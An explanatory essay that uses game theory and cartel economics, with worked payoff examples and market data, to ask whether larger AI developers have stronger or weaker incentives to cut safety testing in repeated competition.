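# Do larger AI developers have stronger incentives to cut safety? Unequal payoffs in repeated competition

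## What it means to defect on safety, and how size could matter

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet's Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each spends time and money on safety work. It tests whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, looks for signs that the model deceives its users, and guards the model against theft. This work slows a company down, and rivals that do less of it may reach the market sooner and take away customers, staff and investors. Each developer may therefore have a reason to take less care than the others, even though all of them would gain if they all took care.

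Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have written extensively about situations of this kind, but their standard examples have identical players. AI developers differ enormously in computing power, income, customers and technical progress. A regulator that can watch only a few companies closely would want to know whether a larger developer has more or less reason than its rivals to cut safety work, and so would a company deciding whose promises to rely on.

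A developer defects on safety when it spends less on safety, or moves faster, than a shared understanding or a public promise calls for, in order to gain on rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield similarly treated a company as cooperating as long as it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, even if it competes on everything else. They also admitted that the line between cooperating and defecting is blurry. Safety spending comes in degrees, a company can fall short without meaning to, and its rivals may not be able to tell. The simplest models leave out these complications and give each player two options, to cooperate or to defect.

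### Two developers and one delay

Suppose two developers, Large and Small, have both promised to test every new model for eight weeks before releasing it. Each now has a model ready. If only one skips the tests, it will have the market to itself for eight weeks.

Each company can earn one of four payoffs. If both test, each earns R, the reward for cooperation. If only one tests, the company that skipped testing earns T, the temptation payoff, and the other earns S, the sucker's payoff. If both skip, each earns P, the punishment payoff. Neither has then gained on the other, and both are selling something riskier than they would have liked. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

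Let Small's payoffs be T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If Large tests, Small earns 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If Large skips, Small earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better either way, and the same reasoning holds for Large, so both skip. Small then earns 1, but would have earned 3 if both had tested.

Releases come round again, though, and a breach this year can affect what a rival does next year. Suppose each company tests for as long as the other has always tested, and after a single breach never tests again. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. How well it deters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a company values the next period relative to this one. A company that keeps its promise earns R in every period, which is worth

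R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A company that breaks it earns T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which the company prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it. A higher value means a stronger temptation to break it. For Small it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.50. When δ is 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 to Small and breaking it is worth 6.5. When δ is 0.4, the values are 5 and about 5.7, so Small skips the tests.

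δ depends on both how patient a company is and how likely it thinks the game is to continue. If Small believed that each release had a 30% chance of ending the contest, its δ could not exceed 0.7, however patient its owners were. Askell and colleagues argued that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, which would weaken the reasons to cooperate. They thought the case for a race with a definite finish was speculative, and that an indefinite contest to stay ahead was a real possibility.

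### Scale and proportion

If Large is ten times as big as Small in every respect, then T = 50, R = 30 and P = 10. Large gains 20 from a breach instead of 2, but it also loses 20 instead of 2 in every later period once cooperation collapses. The critical discount factor is (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is again 0.50, because any common multiplier cancels out of the fraction. Having more at stake therefore doesn't show that a big company has a stronger or weaker incentive to defect, since the gain from a breach and the later losses grow in the same proportion.

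Size can matter only by changing the proportions. The table varies them for Large. Its numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real company.

| Large's position | T | R | P | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times Small in everything | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Rivals can hardly hurt it | 50 | 30 | 22 | 0.71 |
| It gains more from a breach | 70 | 30 | 10 | 0.67 |
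| It has more to lose | 40 | 30 | 5 | 0.29 |

A company with deep reserves and loyal customers might have P = 22. It still earns 22 of its former 30 when everybody skips testing, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter it. Economists have studied this possibility in cartels whose members have unequal production capacity. T = 70 would suit a company with spare chips and a large sales force, which could turn a two-month head start into far more business than Small could. T = 40 and P = 5 fit a company that already has most of the customers. It has few left to win, and it loses the most sales if carelessness across the industry causes an accident that puts the public off AI products.

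Either company can end the agreement, so it lasts only if both want it to. Suppose δ is 0.6 for both companies. Small keeps its promise. If rivals can hardly hurt Large, it gets 75 from keeping its promise and 83 from breaking it, so it defects. If Large instead has more to lose, breaking the promise gets it only 47.5, and it keeps the promise. In that case, if δ fell to 0.45 for both, Small would be the one to defect. The value of δ may also vary with size, because a laboratory inside a rich parent company may be able to wait longer than one that must soon raise money again.

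### Four measures of size

"Size" has at least four meanings in arguments about AI developers: compute and money, market share, AI revenue, and the resources of a parent company. In 2026, the ranking of developers by size depended on which meaning was used.

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train and run its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses it as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, with Anthropic third, Meta fourth at about 1 million and SpaceXAI fifth at about 0.6 million. The order of the top two is very uncertain, because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The order may also have changed since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute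 and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

Market share depends on which market one counts. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb of visits to chatbot websites, where OpenAI's ChatGPT is far ahead of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Those estimates leave out mobile apps and the programming interfaces through which other software calls a model, and much of Claude's use is of that kind. Business customers give a different picture. The Ramp AI Index, which Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, brings up to date, follows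 what American firms pay for AI through the finance platform Ramp. In October 2026 Anthropic led it with 44.8% of firms to OpenAI's 40.6%, as Inc. Russia (2026) reported. (Accounts differ on whether the base is every firm on the platform or only those that pay for AI, which does not affect the order.)

Anthropic was larger than OpenAI by AI revenue, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but the two companies have counted revenue differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when another company sells access to its models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counted only 20% until 2026. This difference may account for some of the gap, but it doesn't account for Anthropic's growth. Moran puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

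Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned a profit of $26.17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). That is roughly the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic that quarter. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Alphabet also planned to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on capital projects during the year.

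| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.58 million |
| Share of visits to chatbot websites, September 2026 | 56.4% | 9.6% | 25.0% |
| AI revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion | no separate figure |
| Parent company's revenue, July to September 2026 | no parent | no parent | $127.6 billion |

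So "the largest developer" could be any of the three. The choice of measure also matters to the argument because each measure affects the payoffs differently. Spare compute mostly raises T, since it lets a developer exploit a head start quickly. A rich parent raises P, because income from search advertising will cover the developer's costs even if the AI business does badly. A large market share can lower both T and P. A company that is large on one measure and small on another, as OpenAI and Anthropic both are, may face opposing incentives.

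The developer with the most capable system has the technical lead, and it need not be the larger firm on any of the four measures. Outsiders try to judge who leads by giving different models the same tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists one such trial, which it ran in November 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Outsiders can compare only the systems they can access, and a new release can change the ranking within weeks. Compute and revenue also change quickly in this industry, but a company does not usually lose its data centers because a rival has released a better model.

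### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Everything so far assumes T > R, meaning that a company does better by being careless when its rival is careful. Several writers reject this assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing toward artificial general intelligence, in which racing is the dominant strategy for both sides, and then objects that racing raises risks for whoever does it and makes opponents more likely to race too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states, argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the players could end up in either.

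A shared danger can turn one game into the other. Small's original payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that takes 30 off Small's payoff whenever either or both developers skip testing, the expected loss is 3. T then falls to 2, P to −2 and S to −3, while R stays at 3. Small now prefers to test if Large tests (3 against 2) and to skip if Large skips (−2 against −3). With these numbers, it should test if it thinks Large is more likely than not to do so. The game changes once the expected loss from disaster exceeds T − R, which is 2 here, so with a loss of 30 the risk must be above about 7%. People who disagree about which game applies often disagree about this risk, or about how bad the disaster would be.

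Unequal players may face different games. If Small would lose only 10 in the disaster, its T falls only to 4, and it still gains by skipping tests while Large tests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead and one behind, that each choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, where a racing state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result, depending on the gap between the states and on how they weigh a catastrophe against a safe victory. If they give catastrophe enough weight, both pause. If they give it little weight, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Two other situations lie in between. In one, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In the other, which a symmetric model could not produce, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races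 because it sees a small chance to overtake.

These results apply only partly to companies. A state that loses control of a superintelligent system suffers the catastrophe along with its population. A company can lose no more than it can pay, as Askell and colleagues observe, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. That keeps T high and makes the prisoner's dilemma more plausible for firms than for governments.

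Players may also not want mutual restraint at all. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6 in each round. Because P is greater than R, two players who both cut safety do better in that round than two who both take care, which game theorists call Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only because the risk of disaster builds up over many rounds. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each over the whole race, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual care is therefore better for them only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Developers who put the risk below that would have no reason to agree to mutual restraint.

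Public statements do not show which game the developers are in. In September 2026, [as Moran reports,] Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. His appeal is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in both games each player would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. If all its rivals did slow down, a company would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would slow down too in a stag hunt.

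The dispute also matters less once play repeats. Suppose Small chooses once between following the grim trigger and skipping the tests every time, with its original payoffs and δ at 0.6. Small gets 7.5 if both companies follow the trigger, 6.5 if it always skips against a trigger player, 2.5 if both always skip, and 1.5 if it follows the trigger against a company that always skips. This is the payoff ordering of a stag hunt, although each round is a prisoner's dilemma. With δ at 0.4, the same calculation gives a prisoner's dilemma again. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

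### What makes cooperation likelier

The five conditions that Askell and colleagues identified apply in either game. A company is more likely to cooperate when it is more confident that others will cooperate (High Trust), expects more from mutual cooperation (Shared Upside, a higher R), loses less by being careful alone (Low Exposure, a higher S), gains less by exploiting others' care (Low Advantage, a lower T), or would be hurt more if everyone defected (Shared Downside, a lower P).

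Three of these conditions appear in the formula for the critical discount factor, which falls when R rises, T falls or P falls. S is missing because the grim-trigger calculation covers only the company that breaks the agreement, and that company never receives S. Together with trust, S determines whether a company will risk being careful before it knows what its rivals will do.

Law and customers can change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make a drug company bear more of the cost of its failures. Those pressures were weaker for AI, because buyers can seldom judge how safe a system is and harm often falls on people who never bought it.

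The five conditions don't mention size, but they apply to each company separately, and the altered versions of Large are easy to describe with them. The version that rivals can hardly hurt lacks Shared Downside, the version that gains 70 from a breach lacks Low Advantage, and the version with more to lose has both. Askell and colleagues single out the distance between competitors instead. They think close frontrunners make the problem worse because a small gain in speed can change who is ahead, whereas a frontrunner with a wide lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed.

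People disagree about how a developer's size affects its incentive to defect. Some think larger developers are more tempted, because they can exploit a breach on a greater scale and survive the retaliation. Others expect larger developers to be more careful, because they have more to lose from an accident or a collapse of trust. Still others think size is the wrong variable, and that a developer's place in the race and the number of its rivals explain more than its revenue or chips do.

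## The case that larger developers are more tempted

The most fully developed argument that size makes a firm more tempted comes from the economics of cartels, groups of rivals that agree to keep prices high. Cartel members face much the same temptation to break their agreement as developers that have all promised to test their models. Competition authorities want cartels to collapse, so economists have studied which industries can sustain them. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, describe a clear consensus that agreements are harder to sustain among unequal firms, and laboratory experiments with firms of unequal capacity have found the same.

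The usual explanation is that the largest firm can serve more of the customers it takes from its rivals, and that the rivals are too small to do it much harm afterwards. Size here means productive capacity, and the nearest equivalent for an AI developer is compute.

### Unequal capacities

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003) formalized the argument in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*. In their model, M customers each buy one unit and will pay at most 1 for it. Production costs nothing, but firm i can make at most kᵢ units per period. A firm's capacity above M counts as M, because it can't sell to more customers than exist. The firms' total capacity is K. They agree to charge 1 and share the customers in proportion to capacity, so firm i sells kᵢM/K units. If one firm charges slightly less than 1 while the others keep to the agreement, it sells everything it can make and earns almost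 kᵢ, but a price war follows.

How much the price war hurts depends on the smaller firms. Suppose they could serve the whole market without the largest one. Then no firm has any customers that its rivals could not take, and the war drives every firm's profit to zero. With T = kᵢ, R = kᵢM/K and P = 0, the critical discount factor is

(kᵢ − kᵢM/K)/kᵢ = 1 − M/K.

With 100 customers and three firms that can each make 50 units, K is 150. Each firm sells 33.3 units under the agreement, or 50 in the period when it breaches, and the critical discount factor is 1 − 100/150, or 0.33.

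Now let the capacities be 30, 30 and 90. Total capacity is still 150, but the two small firms can serve only 60 customers between them. The other 40 must buy from the large firm or go without, so it can charge them the full price however fierce the price war becomes. The large firm earns 60 by cooperating, 90 in the period of the breach and 40 in every later period. Its critical discount factor is

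(90 − 60)/(90 − 40) = 0.60,

which is also its share of total capacity, 90/150. Compte and colleagues proved that the two numbers always match when the smaller firms cannot serve the market by themselves. If δ is 0.5, each of three equal firms gets 66.7 from keeping the agreement and 50 from breaking it. The large firm in the unequal industry gets 120 from keeping it and 130 from breaking it.

| Capacities | Largest firm's income under the agreement | Its income in a price war | Critical discount factor |
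|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 33.3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 40, 40, 70 | 46.7 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 30, 30, 90 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 10, 10, 130 | 83.3 | 80 | 0.83 |

This argument depends mostly on weak retaliation. In each of the first three rows, a breach raises the largest firm's sales by half, so the threshold rises only because the price war hurts the firm less. In the last row, a breach raises its sales by just a fifth, from 83.3 to 100, but a price war would cost it only 3.3 per period.

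Inequality can sometimes make an agreement easier to sustain. If total capacity is 300, twice as much as before, three equal firms could each serve the whole market alone, and the critical discount factor is 0.67. With capacities of 50, 50 and 200, it is only 0.50, because the two small firms can still serve the whole market together and each of them has less to gain from a breach. The case against large firms therefore applies when capacity is fairly scarce. The proofs also cover only agreements in which each firm's market share stays constant, even during a punishment. Compte and colleagues showed that part of the result holds without that restriction. When capacity is scarce and δ is just high enough for three equal firms to cooperate, full cooperation fails if the smallest firm has less than two thirds of the largest firm's capacity.

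Compte and colleagues applied the model to Nestlé's 1992 bid for Perrier. They estimated that Nestlé and its competitor BSN could each bottle about a third of the water that France bought in a year, and that Perrier could bottle more than all of it. Those capacities give a critical discount factor of about 0.60. A simple merger of Nestlé and Perrier would have raised it to about 0.75, making collusion harder. But the two companies also planned to sell the Volvic spring to BSN, which would have left two firms of similar size, and the critical discount factor for two equal firms is 0.50. Competition authorities often require such transfers to stop one firm from dominating, but Compte and colleagues warned that they may help the remaining firms collude. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants a safety agreement to last would prefer the more equal industry.

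### The small firms are tempted too

Small firms can be as tempted as the large one. In the example with capacities of 30, 30 and 90, the critical discount factor is 0.60 for all three firms.

The reason is that the large firm can always earn 40 by charging the full price to its captive customers. It will therefore never cut its price below 40/90, or about 0.44, where selling all 90 units would earn the same 40. In a price war, a small firm can earn about 13.3 by selling all 30 of its units just below that price. It earns 20 by cooperating and 30 in the period when it breaches the agreement, so its critical discount factor is (30 − 20)/(30 − 13.3) = 0.60. If a price war left it with nothing, the factor would be 0.33. The large firm's guaranteed income makes a price war less harmful to every firm, which gives them all less reason to keep the agreement.

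The large firm is more tempted in absolute terms, because it gains 30 from a breach and a small firm gains 10. Relative to income, the temptation is the same, since each firm earns half as much again for one period and then permanently loses a third of its original income. The absolute amounts matter only when some cost of a breach does not grow with the firm. For example, a fixed fine of 12 would more than cancel a small firm's gain, so the small firm would never break the agreement. The large firm would still gain 18 in the period of the breach, and its threshold would fall only to 0.47.

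This tie between large and small firms depends on how they share the customers, because a firm's temptation to breach rises with its capacity relative to the customers it already has. A split in proportion to capacity gives an agreement its best chance, but firms may not arrive at it. If the large firm served 50 customers instead of 60, its critical discount factor would be (90 − 50)/(90 − 40) = 0.80. If it served 70 and each small firm 15, a breach would double a small firm's sales but raise the large firm's by less than a third, so the small firms would be more tempted.

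The tie also depends on the kind of punishment. The small firms cannot push the large firm's income below 40. A small firm has no such protection, because the other two firms can make 120 units, enough to serve all 100 customers. If those two could hold a small firm's income at zero, its threshold would be 0.33 and the large firm would be more tempted than the small one. But the large firm would have to accept very low prices to carry out that punishment, and Compte and colleagues thought it might be reluctant.

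Large firms are more clearly the ones tempted to cheat in a model where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Madio and Pignataro (2022), in *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm*, study two firms with unlimited capacity and one with very little. If the small firm's capacity is no greater than its cartel quota, it already sells all it can make under the agreement, so it cannot gain by cheating. The large firms have to hold back their own output to make room for it. When all three sell the same product, the formulas give the large firms a critical discount factor of 0.53 if the small firm has no capacity and 0.82 if its capacity equals its quota, while the small firm's is zero in both cases. As the small firm's capacity grows further, its temptation grows too, but never exceeds that of the large firms.

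### From prices to safety

When the argument is applied to AI, the 100 customers become the people and companies that want to use AI models, and each firm's capacity becomes the computing power it has for serving them. Keeping the agreement means testing each new model for the promised eight weeks, and undercutting means releasing it early. Customers switch to the newer model, up to the number that the developer's chips can handle. Its rivals retaliate by dropping their own tests and releasing faster. The large developer's guaranteed income comes from customers its rivals don't have enough chips to serve, however good their models are.

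On this reading, the argument is more about spare compute than size. A developer with many chips and few customers has a great deal to gain from attracting more users, while one whose data centers are already full has little to gain, even if it is the largest in the industry. According to the figures from Epoch AI and Similarweb, Google has almost as much compute as OpenAI but less than half as many chatbot visits, which would make Google the more tempted of the two. The comparison is very rough, though, because developers also need chips to train models.

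The comparison between cutting prices and cutting safety fails in several ways. A lower price attracts customers in itself, but few customers want a model because its developer tested it less. Skipping tests only gets the model out sooner, which helps little if a rival's carefully tested model turns out to be much better. Games such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* avoid this problem by having players choose directly between safe and unsafe development, where an unsafe round moves a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one. A price war also harms only the firms, whereas careless development could cause an accident that harms others. If the accident frightened customers away from AI altogether, the large developer could lose even its 40 captive customers.

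Capacity is also much less fixed in AI than in a bottling plant. Small developers can rent computing power from cloud companies, and if they can do so quickly, they can retaliate. If the two small firms each expanded from 30 to 50 while the large one stayed at 90, together they could serve the whole market. The large firm's guaranteed income would disappear, and the critical discount factor would fall from 0.60 to 0.47.

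Retaliation may be slow, however. A shop can match a rival's price the next morning, but a developer that has no new model ready may need months to respond. If the large firm in the original example enjoyed two periods of breach income before any retaliation, it would keep the agreement only if

60 ≥ 90(1 − δ²) + 40δ²,

which requires δ² to be at least 0.60 and δ to be at least 0.77. The same delay would raise the small firms' threshold just as much, so it is a reason to expect defection in general and not from large developers in particular.

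The most serious difference may be that outsiders can hardly see a breach. In the model of Compte and colleagues, every firm observes every price. Garrod and Olczak instead assume that firms see only their own prices and sales, and that demand varies unpredictably. A firm whose sales drop may be unable to tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell, so the firms sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated. These false alarms make cooperation less valuable. For two equal firms, a 20% chance of a false alarm per period raises the critical discount factor from 0.50 to 0.63. Similarly, a developer that loses customers after a rival's launch can't easily tell whether the rival skipped its tests or built a better model.

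When breaches are hard to see, small firms also become a concern. Garrod and Olczak found that the smallest firm's breaches are the hardest to detect, because it takes so few customers from each rival. The smallest firm therefore makes monitoring worse, although its size had no effect on the threshold in the original model. The largest firm still makes punishment weaker.

### Too important to fail

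Larger developers may also be more tempted to cut safety because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the losses. Governments have rescued banks whose collapse would have brought down others, and a developer whose models run payment systems or military software might expect the same treatment. Size here means how much damage the developer's customers would suffer if it suddenly closed, for which market share is a rough measure.

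In the earlier game with a 10% chance of a disaster, a developer that stood to lose 30 preferred to test if its rival did, while one that stood to lose only 10 still gained by skipping the tests. A developer that would lose 30 but expects the government to cover 20 has the same incentive to skip the tests as one that would lose 10. The expected rescue turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, at least for that developer.

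Banking offers some evidence. In 1984 American regulators protected all the depositors and bondholders of Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, and the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. This explains why a large bank might expect a rescue, but it doesn't show that the expectation changes the bank's behavior. A better test came from Germany, which agreed in 2001 to end the public guarantees that had covered its savings banks. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the savings banks responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. Many of these banks were small, so the result supports the claim that guarantees encourage risk, but it bears on size only if large firms are more likely to have a guarantee.

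That link is uncertain for AI developers. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that others would replace any developer that failed. Many customers could move to another model, whereas a depositor cannot move money that a bank has already lost. The owners of a rescued company may also do badly. Continental's shareholders lost nearly everything, and the government replaced its top managers. Such a rescue mainly protects lenders, who then have less reason to worry about the borrower's risks. The argument is therefore weaker for a developer that raises its money by selling shares than for one that borrows heavily to build data centers.

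### When the smallest firm is the weak point

Size has the opposite effect in another model from the research on cartels. Kühn (2004), in *The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets*, measures a firm's size by the number of products it sells and puts no limit on how much it can produce. Under these assumptions, the smallest firm is the most tempted to break the agreement.

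In a made-up example, ten products sell 10 units each, and discounting a product draws one customer from each rival product. A firm with two products has eight rival products to draw from, so if it discounts both, it gains eight customers on each and raises its sales by 80%. A firm with six products has only four to draw from, so discounting all six raises its sales by 40%. The larger firm gains more customers in total, 24 against 16, but its proportional gain is half as large because most customers are already its own.

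Once a price war has begun, the temptation is reversed. The firms are supposed to charge very low prices for a while as punishment, but Kühn shows that the largest firm has the most to gain by raising its prices early, which makes it a poor enforcer. A small firm that expects this has even less reason to keep the agreement. These results depend on all firms charging the same price during the punishment, and Kühn found more complicated price effects after removing that restriction.

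Kühn attributes the contrast with Compte and colleagues to the asset that makes a firm large. A firm with idle capacity wants to fill it, while a firm that already sells most of the products in a market has fewer customers left to win. An AI developer with many spare chips resembles the large firm in Compte and colleagues' model, and one that already serves most users resembles the large firm in Kühn's. The same company can be both, in which case the first model implies that it is more tempted to cut safety and the second implies that it is less tempted.

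Firms may also differ in their costs, as developers do if some can run their models more cheaply. Suppose customers will pay up to 10, and serving each one costs one firm 2 and its rival 4. When the firms cooperate, they both charge 10 and divide 100 customers equally. The lower-cost firm earns 400 per period by cooperating and 800 in the period of a breach. In the price war that follows, it can still take the whole market at just under 4 and earn about 200 per period. Its critical discount factor is (800 − 400)/(800 − 200), or 0.67. The higher-cost firm earns 300 by cooperating, 600 by breaching and nothing in a price war, so its critical discount factor is 0.50 and it is less tempted to breach.

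*Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) showed that this conclusion depends on the punishment being mild. If the efficient firm broke the agreement, its rival could offer to sell at 2. The efficient firm would have to match that price and would earn nothing, while the rival would lose no money because all the customers would buy from the efficient firm. Both firms' critical discount factors would then be 0.50. It is hard to imagine an AI developer doing the same, since it would have to offer a model on ruinous terms and rely on nobody accepting. The threat would also fail against a firm with more capacity, because the 40 captive customers in the earlier example have no other supplier, whatever price the small firms quote.

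*Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) models firms that choose quantities and own unequal shares of an asset that affects their production costs. A more unequal distribution again makes an agreement harder to sustain. But the main obstacle is the least efficient firm, as *Imperfect collusion in an asymmetric duopoly* (Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita, 2018) notes. According to *Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy* (Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, 2007), such a firm gains little from the agreement compared with what it could earn by breaking it. A small developer might be in the same position under a pacing agreement that preserved its rivals' lead. Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita add that even two very unequal firms can always sustain some weaker form of cooperation. For developers, that might mean agreeing to three weeks of testing when they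 couldn't sustain an agreement on eight.

These models support a narrower version of the claim that larger developers are more tempted. If one developer has much spare compute and its rivals have too little to take its customers, an agreement on safety will be fragile, and the rivals cannot remove the large developer's temptation by retaliating more cleverly. This holds only while compute is scarce and hard to rent. A large market share does not have the same effect, and in Kühn's model it makes a firm less likely to cheat. The models agree more about the effects of inequality than about which firm is likely to cheat. Even on inequality, real cartels do not fit the theory neatly, and some were organized by a large firm. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, found that the European Commission mostly expected unspoken collusion between two firms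 of similar size, but they noted that the facts about outright cartels look different.

All of this concerns firms that have joined an agreement, but a small firm may never join. In Bos and Harrington's model in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, the largest firms can form a stable cartel if they are patient enough, while a sufficiently small firm stays outside, charges slightly less than the cartel and sells all it can make. The cartel can tolerate this because the outsider has little to sell. Members of a safety agreement might not be able to tolerate an outsider, since a developer with few customers could still release a model that does a great deal of harm.

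## The case that larger developers are more careful

If two developers' models share the same fault, the developer with a hundred times as many users will harm about a hundred times as many people. It will face more complaints and lawsuits, but it has to find and fix the fault only once. Safety work that costs the same however many people use a model is therefore better value for a large developer than for a small one. Size here means how much people use a developer's models, and market share is the closest measure of that.

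### One investment, many users

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turned this idea into a formula. Tsoy assumes that one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build it into their products. A travel agency, for instance, might use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce such accidents by collecting more safety training data, though each addition helps less than the one before.

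Let k be the amount of safety data and b/k^β the cost of accidents per unit sold. The learning exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. Each unit of data costs λ. A measures how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises, and it is proportional to the firm's output. The firm chooses k to minimize the sum of its accident costs and its safety costs:

Ab/k^β + λk.

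At the minimum, one more unit of data saves exactly what it costs, so βAb/k^(β+1) = λ. Solving for k gives

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

All firms in the main model have the same costs. In an appendix, Tsoy lets costs differ, so some firms sell more than others, and the formula gives each firm its own level of k. With β = 1, k grows with the square root of output. The table compares two firms, with b and λ set to 1 and A equal to output.

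| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 |
| Safety investment | 10 | 20 |
| Safety investment per unit sold | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Accident costs per unit sold | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total accident costs | 10 | 20 |

The larger firm invests twice as much in total and half as much per unit sold. Each of its customers is half as likely to have an accident, but it still has more accidents overall because it sells four times as much. If extra data helped less, with β = 0.34, the larger firm would invest 2.8 times as much as the smaller one and its accident rate would be only 30% lower. (Any safety training that the supplier has already done counts toward k, and the firm pays only for the rest.)

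Which firm is more tempted to break a safety agreement depends on how the agreement sets the required investment. A pledge to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety is harder on large developers. If both firms promised to invest 0.10 per unit sold, the larger one would owe 40, which is twice what it would choose for itself. A common minimum standard is harder on small developers, because if both firms promised to invest 20, the smaller one would owe twice what it would choose.

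The argument also requires that safety measures cost a large developer no more than a small one. Suppose a measure prevents accidents that would cost a developer 1 for every million users. If the measure costs 4, a developer with 2 million users would save only 2 and skips it, while one with 20 million users would save 20 and adopts it. Now suppose the measure is to delay a release, which costs 2 in lost sales for every million users. The small developer would lose 4 to save 2 and the large one would lose 40 to save 20, so neither delays. A larger developer therefore has more reason to pay for research, testing staff and better security, but no more reason to delay a finished model.

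The unequal firms in Tsoy's appendix are customers of an AI developer, not developers themselves. In Tsoy's model, the developer pays none of the accident costs directly. It invests in safety because it can charge more for access to a safer model, but it may invest too little because its customers keep part of the gain. Suppose the developer captures half the gain and needs four times the data to double the effect of its training, while its customers pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own. By Tsoy's formulas, it then collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the whole industry's profit. With twice as many client firms, it would collect four times as much data, because the same training serves them all. So a developer with more business customers has more reason to invest in safety.

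Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Everyday errors become more common as more people use an AI system. But a catastrophe might need only one criminal with access to a dangerous system, so even a developer with very few customers could enable one.

### Assets at stake

Tsoy also considers what would happen if the law moved some of the customers' liability for accidents to the developer. The developer would pass the cost on through its access fees, and nothing else would change. That result assumes that everyone can pay what they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that can't. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to prevent that accident than one that causes $30,000 of damage. On this argument, the relevant measure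 of a developer's size is the wealth a court could take from it.

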